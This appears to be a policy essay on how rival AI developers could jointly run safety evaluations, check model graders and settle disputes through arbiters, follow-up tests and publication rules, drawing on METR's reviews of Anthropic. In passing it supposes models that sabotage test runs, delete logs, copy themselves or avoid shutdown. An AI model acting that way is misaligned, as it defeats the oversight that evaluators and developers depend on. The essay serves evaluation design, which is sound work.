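Analysts can reach conflicting answers from the same dataset. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records, covering 2,053 football players and 3,147 referees, and asked whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found none. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data* points out that no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the disagreement was less severe than the range suggests. The teams had adjusted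 for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs readily explained the differences in their results.

Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran a similar project with brain scans. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, 70 teams received scans of 108 people and tested nine yes-or-no hypotheses about activity in particular regions. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* reports that this affected their results and conclusions.

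The widest disagreement came from a study of whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data. The teams submitted 1,253 usable statistical models. A quarter of these showed a significant negative effect, 17% showed a significant positive one, and most of the rest showed no significant effect. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

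The organisers recorded 107 common choices made by the teams, as well as the teams' expertise and beliefs, but these factors left 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. The teams also had little incentive to exaggerate, because everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of support for social policy. Immigration may well affect attitudes to pensions and to unemployment benefits differently. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered in *Reply to Engzell* that they had set out to reproduce a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Both points are fair, and together they suggest that a vague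 question causes much of the disagreement.

AI developers should be able to do better, because a sabotage test is an experiment that they control and its main result is a simple count. But a question such as "Which model is more deceptive?" leaves as much room for choice as the one about immigration. The developers need one shared analysis plan that specifies the measure. Separate plans are not enough, since the immigration teams had submitted theirs before running their models.

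### Checking the grader

The remedies below draw on the institutes' exercises and analysts' studies. The institutes have tried some of them, but there is no sign that rival developers have used them together.

People can check a grader by reading a sample of transcripts without knowing which model produced them or how the grader scored them. The sample must include passes as well as failures. Suppose the grader in the earlier example scores 1,000 runs of each model and marks 40 of A's runs and 88 of B's as failures. A random sample of 200 runs of B's model would contain only about 18 of those failures, so it is better to read all 128 marked failures and mix in 200 random passes from each model.

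If the reviewers make no mistakes, they will find that 10 of A's reported failures and 58 of B's were safe answers, which leaves 30 real failures for each model. The gap disappears after they have read 528 of the 2,000 transcripts. But if they find no missed failures among the 200 passes they read from each model, up to about 1.5% of all passes could still be failures the grader missed. That would add roughly 14 failures per model, so each model's true failure rate could be as high as 4.4%.

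If there are too many reported failures to read, the developers can estimate the grader's error rates from a sample and rearrange the formula. With r as the reported rate,

f = (r − e) / (s − e)

For B's model this gives (0.088 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 3%. The developers must estimate the error rates separately for each model. If they used the average false-alarm rate of 3.5% for both, the corrected failure rates would be 0.5% for A's model and 5.5% for B's, leaving the gap as large as before.

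The correction also needs many human labels. If reviewers estimate B's false-alarm rate from 200 safe answers, the 95% interval is about 2.7% to 9.3%, and the corrected failure rate could be from zero to 6.3%. With 2,000 safe answers, the range for the corrected rate narrows to between 1.9% and 4.1%.

Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two trained reviewers who could not see which models had written the answers agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Reviewers in the institutes' fraud and data-leak exercise disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Developers with different privacy policies could disagree about the same case, so each should choose some of the reviewers, and the report should include how often the reviewers differed.

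Reviewers may also defer to the grader. After feedback from an earlier exercise, the institutes moved the graders' verdicts off the main sheet that reviewers filled in, but kept them available for reference. Rival developers should withhold the verdicts until the reviewers have finished.

More precise questions can reduce disputes. Korea and Singapore gave their grader five to 15 yes-or-no conditions for each task, worded as factually as possible. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed any passwords for software services rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information". The grader still disagreed with people on 18% of safety judgments at both sites, partly because it sometimes counted looking at private data as a violation even when the agent had not shared it.

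#### Two graders

Each developer could supply a grader, and both graders could score every transcript. Here is an invented set of failure rates:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's grader | 4% | 9% |
| B's grader | 7% | 5% |

Each grader favours its own developer's model. A's grader puts A's model ahead by five points, and B's grader puts B's ahead by two. When both graders score the same transcripts, as Awuni and colleagues had them do, A's grader is three points more lenient than B's on A's model, and B's grader is four points more lenient than A's on B's model.

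This pattern does not show which grader is wrong. B's grader may be passing real failures, or it may be correctly passing subtle refusals that A's grader marks as failures. Human reviewers would have to read the transcripts on which the graders disagree. The report should include the number of these transcripts for each model, along with some examples.

Agreement between the graders is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may make the same mistake. In the institutes' fraud and data-leak exercise, both model graders were generally more lenient than people, but stricter in Mandarin. Adding a grader from another company would help, but the choice of company could affect the result. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of a panel of graders altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced between model families.

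Official guidance now supports several of these checks. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to compare model graders with human judgments on a representative sample, check the graders for bias and keep their logs. It also suggests using several graders and calculating how often they agree. But the guidance excludes propensity tests, tests of AI agents and deliberate attacks on safeguards, which made up much of the 2025 exercise.

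#### Two analyses

Once the transcripts and grades are final, each developer should analyse them separately and submit its results before seeing its partner's. Otherwise, the second developer to finish could adjust its analysis until it got the answer it wanted, or drop a correct result because it differed from its partner's. Both should then exchange code and look for the cause of any difference, as the institutes did with the maths scores.

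The developers should distinguish errors from choices when their scores differ. The immigration teams were free to change their results after seeing one another's, but none did. Some results did change after the organisers could not reproduce them and found coding mistakes, or code that did not match the model the team had intended to run. Rival companies are unlikely to be more willing to revise their results than academics with nothing at stake, so their agreement should require each to correct demonstrated errors. If a difference comes from a defensible choice that the shared plan did not cover, such as how to count a run that crashed halfway, the report should give both figures and explain the choice that caused the difference.

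## Settling disputes over what the results mean

Developers can agree on every grade and calculation and still draw opposite conclusions. Suppose developer B's model sabotages 6% of runs in developer A's test. A says the model is too dangerous to release, while B says the test was artificial and the result is reassuring. They need to identify what kind of dispute they are having before they ask anyone to settle it.

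### Four kinds of dispute

| Kind | Example | What could settle it | Can an arbiter settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Did the model delete the log in run 212? | The transcript | Yes |
| Method | Did A's software confuse B's model? | An expert's inspection, or a second run with one change | Usually |
| Interpretation | Would the model do this outside a test? | New evidence, if anyone can get it | Partly |
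| Importance | Is one act of sabotage in 10,000 tasks tolerable? | Nothing in the data | No |

An arbiter with access to the files can settle most factual disputes quickly. In disputes over method, the arbiter can decide whether a set-up broke the registered protocol, but has less authority to choose between two reasonable set-ups. In disputes over interpretation, the arbiter can reject claims contradicted by the data and hold each company to the statements it registered, but several interpretations may remain. If the arbiter ruled on how important a result is, the ruling would present a third set of threat priorities as a finding.

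People often argue about method when they really disagree about importance. The developers can check whether this is happening by swapping their assumptions one at a time. In an invented example, developer A thinks that a tenth of the sabotage seen in the test would carry over to ordinary use, or 6,000 cases per million tasks. Developer B thinks that a thousandth would, or 60 cases per million. Each also has a limit on how much sabotage it would tolerate.

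| Limit per million tasks | With A's estimate (6,000) | With B's estimate (60) |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** A's limit is 100 | Too high | Acceptable |
| **Case 1:** B's limit is 1,000 | Too high | Acceptable |
| **Case 2:** A's limit is 10 | Too high | Too high |
| **Case 2:** B's limit is 10,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

In Case 1, the verdict depends on whose estimate the developers use, so the dispute is about interpretation and better evidence could end it. In Case 2, the verdict depends on whose limit they use, so even if they established that the true figure was 600, A would still object to the release and B would still want to go ahead.

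### Collaborations that ended in agreement

Several adversarial collaborations in psychology show how different kinds of disputes end. One of the earliest addressed a dispute over method between Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Latham had found that people perform as well with goals a manager assigns as with goals they help set, provided the goals are equally hard. Erez had found that people perform better when they help set the goal. In *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988), they worked with a mediator, Edwin Locke, to list the differences between their procedures and test them in four experiments.

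The results differed mainly because of how the experimenters assigned the goals. Erez's experimenters had told people their goal curtly, while Latham's had explained the reasons for it and encouraged them. With an explanation, assigned goals worked about as well as goals that people had helped to set. Neither researcher had to withdraw any data, but Latham had to accept that his result depended on the explanation, and Erez had to accept that participation was not essential.

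Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth had a similar dispute about income and happiness. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income but levelled off at around $75,000 a year. In 2021, Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond that. He had used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working adults how they felt at random moments, collecting about 1.7 million answers. With Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, the two men reanalysed those answers in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

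They found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth, at an income of around $100,000. Among happier people it kept rising, and it rose faster in the happiest group. Kahneman accepted that his earlier questions could not distinguish between degrees of happiness, because most people had given the most cheerful answer available. He and Deaton had really measured unhappiness. Killingsworth accepted that his averages had hidden the pattern among unhappy people.

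The agreement did not commit Deaton, who was not an author, and the analysis used data that one side had already collected. A pattern that suits both parties still needs testing on new data.

### Collaborations that ended in separate statements

Kahneman's earlier dispute with Ralph Hertwig ended differently. It concerned a puzzle about Linda, a fictional woman whose description makes her sound like a feminist. Many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error disappears when researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, and that some people misread the word "and". Kahneman expected the error to persist.

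Hertwig and Kahneman tested their predictions with Mellers as arbiter and published *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). The results depended on details of the questions and did not clearly favor either man's predictions. Each man wrote his own closing discussion.

The paper is now better known for the protocol it recommends, which anticipates many of the problems developers would face:

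- The two sides record in advance which results would change their minds and how they would explain unwelcome ones. The arbiter keeps the record.
- They assume that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating.
- All the parties sign one article. If they still disagree, they add separate discussions, with lengths fixed in advance.
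- They work to deadlines, because delay tends to breed discord.

*The Effect of Horizontal Eye Movements on Free Recall* (Matzke, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2015) combined this approach with pre-registration. Several studies had reported that people remember more words after moving their eyes from side to side. Proponents and sceptics agreed on what they considered the best design, registered the analysis and promised to submit the paper whatever the result. As the sceptics had predicted, eye movements did not improve recall.

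The proponents did not dispute that result, but the two sides disagreed about the earlier studies. The sceptics suggested that questionable research practices might partly explain the positive findings. The proponents replied with an analysis of the published p-values, which they said selective reporting alone could not explain. The new experiment could not settle this question because it had tested eye movements, not how earlier researchers had done their work.

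Agreement came more easily when both sides' original results could be right under different conditions. Latham and Erez had given different instructions, and Kahneman and Killingsworth had used different measures, so each pair could explain the conflict without either researcher having to disown earlier work. In the eye-movement study, one side's prediction failed, but the two sides still disagreed about a larger claim that the test did not cover. These are only four cases, and collaborations that collapsed are less likely to have produced a paper, so we can't use them to estimate how often such collaborations succeed.

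AI developers should look for a condition that explains why their results differ before arguing about who is wrong. If developer A finds sabotage and developer B doesn't, they may have given the model different tools. If they already agree on the facts and the method, there may be no such condition.

### A dispute about AI risk itself

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a much broader question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger exchanged arguments for eight weeks in spring 2023. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, while the worried participants were specialists.

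The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Participants could describe the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused much of the gap.

They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators such as METR would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would have closed only about 5% of the gap, on average. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing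 and how much evidence an extraordinary claim needs.

These forecasts are out of date, because AI has advanced far beyond the systems of early 2023. The institute later checked predictions from an earlier tournament, in which superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and specialists 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute found no clear link between people's long-term worry about AI and their short-term accuracy, so a good record on near-term questions may not show whose threat priorities are sounder. It has since set up a standing panel of experts who regularly make new AI forecasts.

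One evaluation is therefore more likely to help developers agree on what a particular model did than to reconcile their views of AI risk.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the closest current example of an outsider judging how a developer interprets its own evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue for a conclusion about its models, and METR says whether it agrees. No rival developer takes part, so METR doesn't arbitrate between companies.

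The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case into eight numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Reviewers can therefore specify which claims they accept and which they reject.

#### Where they agreed and disagreed

Anthropic's February report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. That spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The dispute was about interpretation, because weak evidence that the risk is low does not show that it is high. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original so readers could see what had changed.

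The autumn reviews followed a similar pattern:

| Review | METR agreed | METR disagreed or had doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 20 October | Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low | The reasons, and whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Automated research, 5 November | The risk of catastrophe from the July models was low | Whether those models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold |

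On misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited ability keeps the risk low, a more capable successor could be dangerous even with the same safeguards.

The dispute over automated research was partly about how to describe a number close to a threshold. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor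 of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but they give different impressions of how close Anthropic was to its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had crossed that threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

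METR also made its own estimate, for which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks holding around 15 interviews at Anthropic and examining internal data. Most of the team concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4.

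People could still dispute whether the threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress plausibly due to automation, had been met. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI's share of the 100% increase would be 80 percentage points, or a factor of 1.8 from AI alone. A strict reader could say this falls short of a doubling, while another could say the uncertainty makes a doubling plausible. An arbiter could rule on this only if Anthropic's policy had specified the calculation.

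#### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would have interpreted it as METR did.

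The October review raised the same problem. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases, redaction removed evidence on the points in dispute.

Anthropic did not contest METR's main findings on acceleration. A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to the company about the redactions on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

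By the end, Anthropic and METR had few factual disputes left. They mostly disagreed about how much secrecy matters when it prevents others from checking a finding about a serious risk, and more analysis of the acceleration data would not settle that.

### Four ways to end a dispute

Rival developers could choose from at least four rules for settling disputes. They have not tried any of these rules in a joint evaluation, so the comparison below draws on the psychology cases and METR's work.

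| Rule | Who appoints and pays | If a side withdraws | How a side could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding arbiter | Both choose before testing and pay equal, fixed fees in advance | The arbiter rules on the data already held | By offering future work, or insisting on someone who shares its priorities |
| Non-binding arbiter | Both choose; they or an outside funder pay | The arbiter reports who left and what the tests had found | By controlling access or editing the text |
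| Agreed follow-up test | Both pay from a reserve; the arbiter approves the design | The registered result stands, with a note about the withdrawal | By delaying, or proposing a test that cannot detect the problem |
| Joint report with signed dissents | Both choose and pay an editor; each writes its own dissent | The other side publishes with the editor | By objecting to everything, or publicising only its own dissent |

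#### A binding arbiter

Binding arbitration is most useful for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a run broke the registered protocol. The ruling determines what the joint report will say, though either company may still disagree with it. It should not dictate whether a company releases a model, since that decision also depends on how much the disputed result matters.

An arbiter who wants to please both sides may split the difference, which rewards exaggeration. Suppose B says A's faulty software raised the failure rate of B's model by five percentage points, and A says it made no difference. The arbiter thinks the true effect was two points but is tempted to settle on 2.5. If B had claimed seven points, the midpoint would have been 3.5.

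Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball uses for salary disputes, discourages this. The arbiter must choose one side's figure without changing it. Here A's zero is closer to two than B's five is, so A wins. B would have won with a claim of three. The method suits disputes over a single number, but it could force the arbiter to endorse a figure they know is wrong. Developers should therefore use it only for disputes they cannot resolve with data.

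#### A non-binding arbiter

A non-binding arbiter publishes an opinion that each side may reject. Companies will accept this more readily than a binding ruling. Anthropic revised its reports during two of METR's reviews, which suggests that a non-binding opinion can still influence what companies write. The arbiter's influence depends on readers seeing the opinion and knowing who wrote it. For its assessment of an Anthropic model in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed this arrangement, but an arbiter between rivals should not let either of them edit its opinion.

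The rule for withdrawal needs care because a silent exit would let the losing side in a dispute between rivals erase the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could have left silently. METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies had shaped the process, and it challenged few redactions. The option to leave silently may persuade a reluctant company to join a pilot, but the protocol by Mellers and colleagues is better for disputes because the arbiter holds the data and can publish without the side that left.

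A developer can also withdraw from only part of an evaluation. During METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. Developers should treat a dropped question as they would a cancelled test, and record who dropped it and when.

#### A follow-up test

When a dispute about method or interpretation produces a testable prediction, the developers should run the test. Psychologists did this after the argument over the camera in the smiling experiment. Each developer could have one follow-up test, as Mellers and colleagues suggested, on the model version used in the original test.

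The side that benefits from delay will be tempted to propose a slow follow-up test. If B's model has failed and its successor is due in two months, a three-month follow-up could delay publication until the result looks irrelevant. The registered result should therefore appear on time, with a note that a follow-up is under way. The arbiter should also reject any test that could not change either side's mind. To let the arbiter judge this, each side would write down what it would conclude from each possible outcome.

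#### Signed dissents

No arbiter can settle a dispute about how much a result matters, so the report should include both developers' positions. Each developer would write its own statement giving its conclusion, the limit or weighting it used to reach that conclusion, and the evidence that would change its view. That way, neither side's priorities dominate the interpretation.

A company should not use its dissent to deny an agreed fact. If the arbiter has found that B's model deleted the log in run 212, B may argue that the deletion was harmless but not that it never happened. Equal length limits would prevent one company from drawing attention away from the other's statement with a much longer one. Companies could still publicise their own side afterwards, so the agreed summary should mention the disagreement in its opening lines, where journalists are most likely to see it.

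The four rules work best together. The developers could send questions of fact and breaches of protocol to an arbiter whose decisions are binding, run follow-up tests when more evidence could resolve a dispute, and use dissents for the rest. A non-binding opinion would help when a dispute about interpretation is too expensive to test.

### Can an arbiter be both expert and independent?

All of this assumes the developers can find a suitable arbiter. Critics doubt that one exists, because people learn to evaluate the most capable models by working with the companies that make them.

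Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges writes that METR would probably have to recuse itself if its employees who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors.

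METR's defenders can cite its finances. It accepts no payment from companies for its assessments and has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*. It also meets at least part of the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. However, Anthropic provided free use of its models for the acceleration study, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

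METR's need for access is probably a bigger problem than money. METR has said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Complete independence is easiest when the evaluator needs nothing from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, but nearly all of METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships.

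Having an arbiter depend on two rivals for access protects the companies better than it protects the public. The arbiter has less reason to favour either company, but a strong reason to keep both happy, perhaps by softening findings that embarrass them both.

Arbiters' expertise also has limits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Even a fully independent AI arbiter often has to rely on judgment that outsiders cannot inspect, whereas an accountant can apply an established standard.

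The objection is strong against giving one organisation the final word on everything, but weaker against an arbiter with a narrow job, because many disputes need only independence or only expertise. A retired judge with no knowledge of AI could decide whether a company missed a deadline or changed a registered pass mark. A specialist with some ties to the industry could explain why a tool failed, and other specialists could check the explanation if the developers published the relevant logs.

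The developers could refer some disputes to a panel of three. Each developer would choose a specialist, and those two would choose a chair who had done no recent work for either company. All three would declare past employment, job offers, investments and close personal ties before the tests began. Neither developer could replace its panellist after seeing a result. The panel would limit the influence of any one member's conflict of interest, but it would not help if all the available specialists shared the same assumptions.

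The developers could also test the panel before relying on it. They would write invented disputes in two versions, identical except that the companies' names were swapped, and give the versions to different panels or to the same panel months apart. If the rulings changed with the names, the panel would be biased. A panel that passed this test could still misjudge both companies in the same way, so some of the disputes should have a known answer, such as whether a deliberately altered model had been told to sabotage its task.

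## Access, confidentiality and the right to publish

Even an unbiased panel can rule only on tests that could be run and results that were kept. Suppose developers A and B each nominate ten tests. Six of A's tests need B's model without its content filters, while all ten of B's can run on A's ordinary product. If B refuses to switch the filters off, A has four usable tests and B has ten. B's access policy has then undone the equal split, even though B removed no tests from the list.

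Control of publication can be just as damaging. In another invented example, outsiders evaluate 100 models and find serious problems in 20. Developers block half of the unfavorable reports and none of the favorable ones. Readers then see 90 reports, ten of which (11%) describe a serious problem, although the true share is 20%. Partners should announce every evaluation before it starts, so that readers would know ten reports were missing and could suspect that those reports described serious problems.

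### The abandoned agreement of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with their lawyers, discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for weaknesses and dangers. The Information first reported the talks in September, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. Each company would have accessed the other's models through an application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

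| Reported term | What it protects | What it costs the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | The model's inner workings | Testers see only what the API returns |
| Commercial models only | Unreleased products | Testers find problems after customers have the model |
| Neither company keeps the other's data | Test scenarios, model outputs or both | Nobody can recheck a disputed grade |

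The last term could cause the most trouble. It is unclear whether "data" meant the tester's prompts, the model's replies or both. If B promises to delete A's prompts and A trusts it to do so, A can reuse its secret scenarios. But if A has to delete the replies from B's model, A's reviewers cannot check the grader, B cannot contest a score, and an arbiter has nothing to examine. The partners could instead have an independent custodian hold an encrypted copy of the transcripts until the deadline for disputes passes, and then destroy it.

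The companies reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", according to coverage that Ehsan quotes second-hand. On 24 September, Ehsan described the deal as dead. The Information's report presented the idea as a possible answer to fears that OpenAI's employees and others had raised about the company's AI, so a revival would not be surprising.

In a commentary on an investment website, Ehsan suggests that the companies may have worried about rivals copying their models, about exposing weaknesses and about legal liability. The commentary is not an account of what the lawyers said. Anyone drafting a new agreement would still face the same problems. The remedies below are proposals, and there is no public record of rival developers trying them together.

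#### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, which Ehsan calls "the quiet obstacle", means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one by using the stronger model's answers. A rival collects the same kind of answers when it tests a model.

This risk does little to explain why this deal collapsed, because the deal covered only models that customers could already use. A programme of 20 tests with 400 runs each would produce 8,000 transcripts per model, mostly about whatever the tester feared. The risk would be greater if the tester had access to an unreleased model or to reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

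A contract can forbid training on the transcripts and limit the tester to the registered number of runs, but B can't easily check what goes into A's training data. The custodian can protect B better by running A's tests and giving A only the scores, the transcripts marked as failures and a random sample of passes. If B's model failed 24 of 400 runs and the sample contained 50 passes, A would receive 74 transcripts instead of 400. But with fewer transcripts, A would be less likely to notice behaviour that nobody had planned to test for, so the custodian should release more if A finds something strange in the sample.

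#### Exposed weaknesses

A rival that finds a way around a model's safeguards could exploit it, or tell customers about it before the developer has a fix. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats voluntarily, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. However, companies can choose what to leave out of these exchanges, and a rival's tests may reveal the weakness a company would most like to hide.

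The partners could borrow a practice from software security, where researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company a fixed time to repair it. A would send B the full details at once, publish the failure rate on the agreed date, and withhold the working attack until B had fixed the flaw or the repair period had ended. A could also keep the details from its sales staff. This would slow the commercial use of a finding, but A's testers would still remember what they learned when they next worked on A's own models.

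#### Liability after a warning

A developer that sells a model after a rival has documented a danger in it will find it harder to plead ignorance. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, said at a conference in September that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because taking part creates a damaging paper trail that a company can avoid by staying out.

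The threat of liability is also one of the few things that would make a company take a competitor's warning seriously. An agreement that removed it would make companies more willing to be tested, but it would also make the results easier to ignore. It would be better to keep the threat and stop testers from creating liability through trivial warnings. A could send B 50 of them in the hope that one would match whatever later went wrong. To prevent this, the partners could reserve formal warnings for results that cross a registered pass mark, with an arbiter confirming that the test followed the protocol.

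If developer A's pass mark alone triggers a warning, A's threat priorities affect developer B's legal position. The warning should state both developers' pass marks and include B's reply, which should either describe a fix or explain why B disagrees. A court could then read the whole exchange.

Legislation could also reduce the advantage developers gain by leaving their models untested. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If that liability applied whether or not anyone had warned the developer, developers would gain less protection by avoiding a rival's tests.

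#### Competition law

Competition authorities may be suspicious when the largest companies in a market meet to compare products. If two developers adopt the same pass mark and then both delay a release, they could appear to have agreed to limit competition.

OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google. OpenAI has an interest in the question, and a regulator might disagree. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption, and a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Claims Journal reported in September that none of the AI proposals before Congress was likely to pass by the end of the year.

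The exemption would let AI companies share information about loss of control, hacking, biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. This list could favour one side. If A cares most about sabotage and B about manipulation, A could discuss its main concern under the exemption, while B would have to rely on ordinary competition law. A fairer exemption would let participants exchange safety tests and results for any risk that one of them had listed beforehand. Until Congress passes an exemption, the partners can reduce their legal risk by keeping prices, customers and launch plans out of their discussions and by deciding separately what to release.

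### Vetoes and delays

Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what outside evaluators publish, and redactions have already kept much of METR's evidence about Anthropic from the public. Giving rivals a veto over each other's reports creates an additional problem. If each company's model fails the other's test, both companies benefit from withholding both reports. A mutual veto gives them equal power, but it also makes publishing neither report the easiest agreement to reach.

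Delaying a report can have much the same effect as vetoing it. OpenAI replaced o1-preview with o1 after twelve weeks. If a tester had finished its work on the day o1-preview came out, and its contract had allowed a 90-day delay, OpenAI could have held the report until six days after the replacement.

The partners could adopt these publication rules:

- Each company publishes on a fixed date, even if the other is not ready.
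- Nobody may redact the list of tests, the failure rates or the registered conclusions.
- Companies may redact only working attacks, personal data and specified trade secrets.
- The report marks every redaction and gives the reason for it.
- An arbiter settles disputes over redactions, and the rest of the report appears on time.

Developers have tried parts of this approach. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 findings on the same day, and Apollo Research is allowed to explain publicly the limits on its work inside OpenAI. The ban on redacting failure rates would be the hardest rule to get developers to accept, because competitors' sales staff would quote those figures.

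### Staff who speak to outside evaluators

Employees have to explain a model's settings, supply logs and tell testers when a result looks wrong. They may hesitate if they are unsure what their employer allows them to say.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how serious that uncertainty can become. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement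 on safety.
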